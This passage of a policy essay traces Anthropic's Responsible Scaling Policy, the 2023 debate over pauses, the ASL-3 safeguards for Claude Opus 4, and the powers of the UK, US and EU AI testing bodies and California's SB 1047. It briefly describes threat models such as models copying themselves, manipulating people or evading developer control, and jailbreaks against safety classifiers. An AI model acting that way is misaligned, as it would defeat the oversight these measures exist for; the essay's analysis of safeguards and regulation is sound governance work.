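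That makes RSPs look worthwhile either way, but only if they do not themselves weaken political will by reassuring lawmakers.

Legislators find it easier to require something companies already do, because the companies have shown that it's feasible and have less reason to fight it. By the same logic, legislators will find it harder to require something no company has tried, such as a long halt to training.

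### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, because the information it could provide about weapons was either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be of much use.

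A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to specify the abilities and warning signs for that level before training an ASL-3 model.

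Anthropic planned to run its tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips) and every three months. It intended the tests to trigger while a model still needed six times as much effective computing power to reach the level that worried the company. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one round could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still need 1.5 times as much to reach that level. Anthropic later estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, a 1.5-fold increase takes about six weeks, so in the worst case the company had about six weeks to run the tests and interpret the results.

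If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too conservative, the company would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

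Anthropic's board could change the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, so the policy's rules were not legally binding. Anthropic compared its approach to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. But governments set safety standards in those industries, and a manufacturer's board can't relax them.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified other gaps. It argued that a government body or an industry association should eventually set standard thresholds. It also pointed out that Anthropic's policy mentioned communicating with governments only for one narrow kind of emergency. That was odd for a policy meant to inspire policymakers, and it mattered because a government that learns about a dangerous model late has less time to act.

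### The dispute of autumn 2023

METR's introduction originally made a bolder case than the version now on its website. In the original opening, which Zach Stein-Perlman reposted in *ARC Evals* on 28 September 2023, METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes, and said it wanted to help labs avoid dangerous situations without undue burdens. Some readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause.

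On 26 October, METR rewrote the passage, now claiming that widespread use of good RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual", but that voluntary commitments would not be enough. METR added that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

Critics of RSPs wanted to tell policymakers directly that AI progress was already too fast. They favoured laws that would restrict frontier companies immediately, above all by limiting the computing power used to train a model. Such a limit is easier to enforce than an RSP in one respect, because an inspector can measure computing power without knowing how to test for dangerous abilities. But it would also block some harmless models, and lawmakers would have to act before anyone had shown them a dangerous one.

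Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered the critics on 14 October in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that pause advocacy, at least in its current form, lacked a coherent policy position, while RSPs were a concrete proposal and basically necessary as a first step. He thought RSPs could "live or die" depending on public support. Christiano and Karnofsky also defended them as a route to regulation. Hubinger's job and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president gave both men a stake in the company, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

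Both sides thought company promises were not enough and that governments would eventually have to act. They disagreed about whether voluntary policies would make good laws more or less likely. Supporters could reply that Congress was nowhere near limiting training, while a company could adopt an RSP the next day. Critics could reply that political will isn't fixed, and that companies could help create it by telling the public that a halt was possible and desirable. A carefully drafted company policy tends to give the opposite impression, that development can continue safely if the right people manage it. METR's disclaimer couldn't settle this disagreement, because a busy legislator may not read a document the way its author intended.

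RSPs also drew effort away from other approaches. One of the critics later guessed that around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had shifted to plans built on testing models and writing commitments around the tests. Others in the field thought this overstated the shift. If the guess is even roughly right, much less effort was left for the campaign the critics wanted. In that case, the later shortage of political support for direct limits is weaker evidence than it seems that such a campaign would have failed.

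The two sides also never settled how firm the promise to pause was. Hubinger presented RSPs as a kind of pause, and Anthropic had written that it would pause if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, finds that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. Karnofsky has written that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. On his account, the policies didn't have to be ironclad, because a company would find it embarrassing to miss a standard it had publicly linked to safety.

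That difference mattered to anyone choosing between the two strategies in 2023. Somebody who wanted a pause might reasonably have supported a firm promise to pause under stated conditions, even without a law. A target backed by embarrassment is worth much less to that person, particularly once missing it would cost a company less than keeping it. (Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.)

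### Other companies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. If it counts as reasonably strong, METR's forecast of more than one such policy within a few months came true. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic.

That same month, governments tried to turn the practice into a norm. At a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The governments supplied a common format and a deadline but no penalties.

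Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Even if all 12 companies had signed at Seoul, at least four of the 16 signatories had no such framework by their count.

This is reasonable evidence that companies will copy a format, but weaker evidence that Anthropic caused them to. METR was already consulting several parties about RSPs before Anthropic published its policy, and the White House and the Seoul hosts were pressing companies for commitments of their own. A count of policies also reveals nothing about how strict they are. METR thought a good RSP needed five things:

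- limits that mark when further scaling would be unsafe;
- protections that match the danger;
- tests that catch it early;
- a readiness to pause;
- a way for outsiders to check that the company is doing what it promised.

A company could publish a framework that looked like Anthropic's, set its thresholds very high, and leave out the last two.

A shared format made company safety frameworks easier to write into law, even where their content was weak. Once most large developers had a framework, a law requiring one would no longer seem radical. California, New York and the European Union later adopted such requirements.

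### The second version

Anthropic replaced its policy on 15 October 2024. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls its approach "exportable", meaning that other companies could adopt it and regulators might one day learn from it. Anthropic listed the Seoul commitments among the promises the policy helped it meet.

The biggest change was in how Anthropic would decide whether a model was dangerous. The first version relied on whether a model triggered a specified test, while the second required staff to make a positive case that the model was far enough below each threshold. They had to identify the most likely ways someone could misuse the model, test it with its safety training removed, and allow for the tools and expertise a realistic attacker would have. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the case was strong enough. If they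 decided it wasn't, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic said it dropped the fixed tests because its most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval in advance was impractical. A legislature moves more slowly than a board and would struggle even more to write such tests into a statute. Anthropic's experience suggests that a workable law would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the company had done internally, and leave the choice of tests to an agency that could update them.

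Some of the changes made the policy less demanding. Anthropic had found that testing every three months forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, so it extended the interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how large a buffer should be. It also decided that the self-copying abilities that would have triggered ASL-3 under the first version didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, and reduced that threshold to a checkpoint for further investigation.

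The same update added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it helped AI advance as much in one year as it did in two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. The second condition equates to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computing power in a year.

Anthropic also addressed one of the gaps IAPS had found. It promised to tell a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and to let staff report violations anonymously. Legislators could require any of these measures without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

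### The escape clauses

METR worried that careful developers might slow down while careless ones kept going, so it suggested that an RSP include an escape clause. The clause in Anthropic's first RSP was narrower than METR had suggested, and the second version widened the clause.

| | METR's suggestion (2023) | Anthropic's first version (2023) | Anthropic's second version (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
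| When it applies | Others' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the developer has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it will probably cause imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help to stop it | Another developer has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world |
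| What the company may do | Continue scaling | Substantially loosen its restrictions | Lower its required safeguards |
| What it owes governments | Tell them its own scaling is no longer safe, and work with them on immediate limits for everyone | Act only in consultation with them | Invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation |
| What it must admit | That its own systems pose immediate catastrophic risks | The case for acting, in public as far as possible | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |

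A careless American competitor would probably not have triggered the first clause. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that when it measured how much danger its own model added, it would not excuse a catastrophic risk on the grounds that other companies' models posed one too. In the second clause, it came to a different answer about much the same situation, reasoning that if a rival was already putting the world at serious risk, its own contribution to that risk would be small.

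If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on Claude protect fewer people, and Anthropic may lose customers and influence because of them.

But every developer after the first can use the same reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unguarded model creates a 5% risk of catastrophe and each further model adds one percentage point. Four more companies could each truthfully say they added little risk, but together they would raise it from 5% to 9%. Only a rule that covers all of them prevents this, which is presumably why Anthropic tied the clause to a duty to argue for regulation.

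However, the duty comes late. METR wanted a developer to lobby intensively first and to continue scaling only if that failed. Anthropic's second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards while making its case to the government. Anthropic also did not define what it would mean to "invest significantly" in making that case.

The government would also find it hard to do its part under the clause, because it would have to write rules just as a race was getting out of control. To persuade the government, Anthropic would need to show that a competitor's model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic had trouble judging how dangerous its own model was, and it would know far less about a competitor's.

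### Level 3 arrives before the proof

A model would reach the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) obtain or make, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

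On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). It had started preparing after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which stayed below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 clearly did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 was past the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer rule this out. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the ordinary ASL-2 rules.

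The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block answers that would help with a weapon. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company was more concerned about universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get past a model's defences and so could help an attacker through a long project, than about someone extracting a single fact, such as the formula for sarin. It paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact, and gave vetted organisations exemptions for legitimate research.

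Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit would make copying them out slow and give the company a chance to notice. The standard covered criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

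The policy changed what the company did. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP, because the work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort, and he says the effect on security was mixed, partly because people disagreed about what the standard required. He helped run the policy, so his praise deserves some skepticism, but he had little reason to invent the problems.

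The attempt to find out whether Opus 4 was actually dangerous went less well. By Karnofsky's account, the evidence was still ambiguous more than nine months later. At 35-fold growth a year, effective computing power increases about 14 times in nine months, so the sixfold buffer in the first version would have run out well before the nine months were up.

This kind of result was likely because Anthropic's rule required it to act once it could no longer prove a model safe, which usually happens before anyone can prove the model dangerous. That is a good way to run a safety programme, but it produces weak evidence for lobbying. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not have told a senator whether Opus 4 could help an amateur build a biological weapon, because it did not know.

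Secrecy further weakened the public case. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks that worried it most to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. It planned to share its list of worrying abilities with government AI safety institutes and an industry association. Withholding the details is easy to defend, but it left most legislators and voters to take the company's word about the danger.

The activation was more useful to lawmakers as a demonstration. A major developer had accepted the burden of proof, added safeguards when it couldn't meet that burden, and still released its best model. Drug regulators already work this way, requiring evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale. Applying the same principle to AI would require legislators to act without proof of danger, and Karnofsky came to think that he and others had overestimated their willingness to do so. On the day of the release,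 *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the United States had no binding regulations on frontier AI and that plans like Anthropic's remained voluntary. Another American developer could have released an equally capable model with none of these protections.

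## 2023 to 2026: What governments could test and enforce

A company that can't tell whether its own model is dangerous needs someone else to check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three public bodies existed that might one day do so: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office, and a small American centre that has since been renamed and is now on its third name. What they could and couldn't do is the best available evidence on whether the labs were right to doubt governments.

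That doubt could be about a government's will, its expertise, its legal authority or its speed. By late 2026 the three bodies looked like this:

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| Money | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission; one outside study calls its projected budget inadequate |
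| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent director | More than 140, including 71 in the two units that matter most for frontier models |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand information and access by law |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

### The UK institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is a research organisation inside the science ministry, and its founders designed it to work like a start-up. It receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges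 more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million, almost twice the institute's annual funding.

The money has paid for staff who know how the labs work. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In 2023 METR had hoped that regulators would hire such people. Britain hired them within about three years, but it has no AI regulator for them to work in.

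The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first technical results in May 2024, announcing them in *Our fourth progress report*. It had tested whether publicly available models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well their safeguards held, and whether they could act on their own. It has since moved on to testing models before release, and by spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the science ministry, DSIT. AISI now also studies whether a model could copy itself, manipulate people or evade its developer's control. It gives away much of the software it uses so that other governments and researchers can run similar tests.

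OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, before releasing it. This shows that a public body can get access to one of the world's most capable models early enough, in principle, for its findings to change the release, which counts against the general claim that governments can't understand frontier AI. But AISI could only advise, so OpenAI would have been free to release Astra even if AISI had found it too dangerous.

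The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in British law. For example, nobody has a legal right to examine a model, developers have no duty to report incidents, and no authority can halt a deployment. Developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the hearings showed that each company sets its own safety thresholds and decides for itself whether it has met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

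Britain's voluntary access to new models had proved fragile weeks earlier. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story retold in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations had it.

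Access resumed within weeks. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he also said a country relying on other people's technology must be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement is.

Parliament could make AISI's access a legal right, but the developers of most frontier models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could enforce the right against them mainly by making testing a condition of doing business in the country. That condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain. A cautious developer will probably offer its most dangerous models to a few customers at home first, and that is when foreign regulators will have the least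 power over it.

It is also unclear how much the government wants the power. Ministers announced new AI protections in October. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### The American centre

The body that Amodei calls CAISSI in his November 2026 letter began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a turn away from "safety". In 2026, the administration added the second S to fit the president's preferred term, "super intelligence".

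The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's official description, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, lists its duties. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests their models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. None of its listed duties lets it demand a model or hold up a release. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the country's main public tester of AI is also charged with resisting some of the rules that other countries might write.

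Even so, the centre had good access. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need these versions to find out what a model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, but companies have strong commercial reasons not to share them.

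Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) suggests that Claude Mythos Preview prompted the Trump administration to do more testing. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Trump had until then opposed government intervention in AI development and had scrapped Biden's rules as a threat to American competitiveness. If Expansión is right, an alarming model changed the minds of sceptical officials, as the labs' argument predicts.

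The new interest did little to strengthen the centre. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then even OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

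In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

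Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being near the president will give the centre more standing, and perhaps more money. The second argument has some force, because the centre has no legal power of its own and its findings matter only if somebody powerful acts on them. But while the reports stay unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is acting on the findings.

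The federal government has also shown that it can restrict a model. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The restriction controlled who could have the models but set no safety standard for them, so it is not the kind of rule the labs say they are waiting for. Still, the administration isn't helpless if it can do this and can apparently get Anthropic to hold a model back from an ally. It also moved quickly, which anyone who says Washington is too slow for AI has to explain.

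A Senate bill would put a similar NIST centre into law and extend until 2035 NIST's special authority to hire technical experts. Most of the work would remain voluntary, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a larger body, a national laboratory for AI, arguing that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department's tasks require.

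### The EU's powers

Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office has legal enforcement powers. The European Commission set it up on 24 January 2024, before the EU AI Act entered into force that August, according to the OECD. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission itself has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The Commission's main powers are in three articles of the Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, using outside experts if it chooses, when the documents aren't enough or when it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual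 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

AISI and the American centre have no comparable powers. They depend on developers' goodwill throughout, which gives them a reason to avoid upsetting developers. The Commission does not need goodwill, though it may learn less from companies that hand over only what the law requires.

The Commission seems to have started with its mildest power. On 29 August it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the trade publication Forkast. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Forkast found no fines in the first month and interpreted this as a deliberate period of gathering information. That's plausible, since an agency that fines a company before questioning it will probably lose in court. But an understaffed agency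 would also begin this way, and a month is too short to tell which explanation is right.

The European Commission has struggled to staff its AI Office. In May 2024 it planned to employ more than 140 people there, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that in 2025 the office had more than 125 staff but no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. News about Mythos later led a Polish member of the European Parliament to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules. The Commission replied that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

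Much of the EU AI Office promotes AI in fields such as robotics and health. The two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models together had 71 people when enforcement began, with about 40 more posts due in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission really wrote to more than 30 developers, it has little more than two people for each. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

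In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare notes that the proposed delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

### Laws and doubling times

Amodei writes that AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU AI Act took longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models began about five years and four months later.

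METR provides a rough way to measure that wait by tracking how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can complete about half the time. If that time doubles every seven months, it doubles about nine times in 64 months, a roughly 500-fold increase. At that rate, if models could complete a one-minute task when the bill appeared, later models could complete a full working day's task by the time the powers arrived.

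The EU looks very slow by this measure, but the result depends on the starting date. The original bill covered particular uses of AI, and general-purpose models were added late. A fairer starting point is arguably ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when legislators could no longer overlook such models. Doubling times have also varied, so the table shows a faster pace alongside the seven-month one.

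| Period | Months | Doublings, one every 7 months | Doublings, one every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to powers | 64 | 9.1 | 16 |
| From ChatGPT's release to those powers | 44 | 6.3 | 11 |
| AI Act, from entry into force to powers | 24 | 3.4 | 6 |
| California's transparency law, start to finish | Under 12 | Under 1.7 | Under 3 |

The third row shows the least excusable part of the delay. Parliament had finished debating the law by August 2024, but legislators had chosen in advance to wait two more years before the EU could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Developers needed some time to prepare, and so did an office that was still hiring. But if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years.

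California's legislature passed a law on frontier AI within a year. It could move that quickly partly because the law requires much less than the AI Act does. A single state also has fewer people to satisfy than a union of 27 countries. Amodei's claim that legislation takes several years is therefore fair for Congress and the EU, but not for every government that can regulate an American lab.

Counting doublings is also a poor way to judge whether a law will be out of date when it takes effect. A statute that named particular tests in 2021 would have been useless by 2026, but one that lets an agency question a developer, examine a model and order its withdrawal works on whatever model exists at the time. According to Forkast, the Commission used its new powers 27 days after receiving them, much less than one doubling at either pace. AISI published test results within about a year of its founding.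 Agencies that have money and authority can apparently keep up reasonably well, and nearly all of the delay comes earlier, while politicians decide whether to give agencies either.

That weakens the labs' argument that regulation can't work because officials will always be behind, but it supports their argument that governments will lack powers when they first need them. A lab that believes the second argument should want governments to pass broad enabling laws early, before anyone knows exactly which dangers will arise. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks, since legislators can pass an enabling law without knowing what the risks are.

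### The weakest part in each place

In the UK, legal authority was the weakest part of government capacity. AISI had the expertise and was well funded by international standards, but a company could refuse it access or ignore its advice without breaking any law. Political will was doubtful too, since the government had a comfortable majority and could have legislated at any time after AISI's founding, but had not.

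A lack of political will, at least among those in office, limited testing and enforcement in the United States. The administration restricted models when it saw a threat to national security, and tested them when Mythos alarmed it. But it left its testing centre with no permanent head and about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord. American expertise is harder to judge because some of it is secret. Expansión cites media reports that the National Security Agency has been testing Mythos itself.

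For most of this period, the EU's main weakness was that it moved slowly. After its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the bigger problem was having too few experts to assign to each company.

So only the EU really fits the picture of a willing government that moves too slowly. This matters for the labs' case because a company can do more about some of these weaknesses than others. It can't shorten the EU's procedures, but it can lobby for a British statute or an American budget, and OpenAI did ask for the budget. A lab that mistakes a government's lack of will for slowness may overlook its own influence on that will.

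### Competition for staff

Public expertise might also be scarce because the labs hire the experts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many of them joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Most of them presumably don't work on safety, but a company that attracts people by being careful is competing for those who might otherwise want to test models for a government. Amodei doesn't count this as a drawback of the race to the top. He describes candidates choosing between Anthropic and other companies, where Anthropic's hiring pushes rivals to improve. When a candidate turns down AISI for Anthropic, the government loses a potential tester and no rival lab learns anything.

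The labs can also pay far more than a government normally does. AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to compete for staff there. The Commons committee says AISI's work depends on access to talent, and it wants the government to protect that access.

It is much less certain whether this amounts to a drain. The public bodies advertise hires in the other direction, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to AISI and from Google to the EU AI Office, though they naturally advertise their successes. They also recruit from one another. Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early member of the EU's safety unit, came from AISI. Testing for a drain would require counting the people who leave these bodies, finding out where they went and comparing their pay before and after. Without that evidence, competition for staff is a plausible reason for slow hiring, but it can't be assumed to be the main one.

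The American centre's problems have simpler explanations than competition from the labs for staff. It has lost staff, but it has also lost two directors in a year, changed its name twice and been pulled between the Commerce Department and the White House. Its $10 million budget would be a problem even if the labs stopped hiring. If an experienced AI researcher cost $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, an invented figure that is probably low for a frontier lab, the whole budget would pay for 25 researchers and leave nothing for computers.

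## 2024 to September 2026: Which company practices became law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to act against a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. The British and American testing bodies still lack that power. The bill would also have made several promises in company safety policies legally binding. The legislature passed it less than a year after Anthropic published the first of those policies, so it is an early test of the claim that a careful lab's practices spread into law.

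### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, aimed the bill at models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Only a few large companies were likely to build one soon. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

- publish a safety and security protocol before training began, with sensitive details removed, and be able to shut the model down completely;
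- assess before release whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure;
- keep the model out of use, except for training and testing, if the risk of such harm was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

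The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. These fines would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but an injunction would not have depended on harm.

One clause suited the race to the top particularly well. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A company that improved its precautions would therefore have raised the standard for its rivals, giving them a reason to copy it even if they cared nothing about safety.

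### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair that it did not support the bill in its current form. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company for inadequate precautions when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months drafting its RSP and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It expected a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models to make mistakes too, and a company can't revise a statute as it can its own policy.

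Anthropic wanted the state to require companies to publish a protocol but let them decide its contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them, because they can train the models to refuse. It contrasted them with a laptop maker, which nobody blames for a terrorist's plans because it can't prevent them.

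In the letter, Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, the agency that would have written guidance on the protocols. It wanted to narrow whistleblower protections, remove a rule requiring cloud companies to check who their customers were, and allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours. Anthropic committed to supporting the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested.

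California's legislature made many of the changes Anthropic had requested to SB 1047. It removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, the customer checks by operators of computing clusters, and the annual audit.

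Amodei signed the second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) described the new version of the bill as roughly halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company believed, without being certain, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it did not ask Newsom to sign. It still disliked the injunctions and thought the rules for auditors might distract them from safety, though it expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable.

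In 2023, Anthropic had not given slow regulation as a reason for building AI. By August 2024, Amodei was writing that national security risks might be best handled in Washington, but that he feared Congress would not act soon enough. He used this concern to argue for letting a state legislate.

### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, because chemical and biological weapons are matters of national security and because state agencies would compete with federal ones for the few people who understood the risks. It also warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

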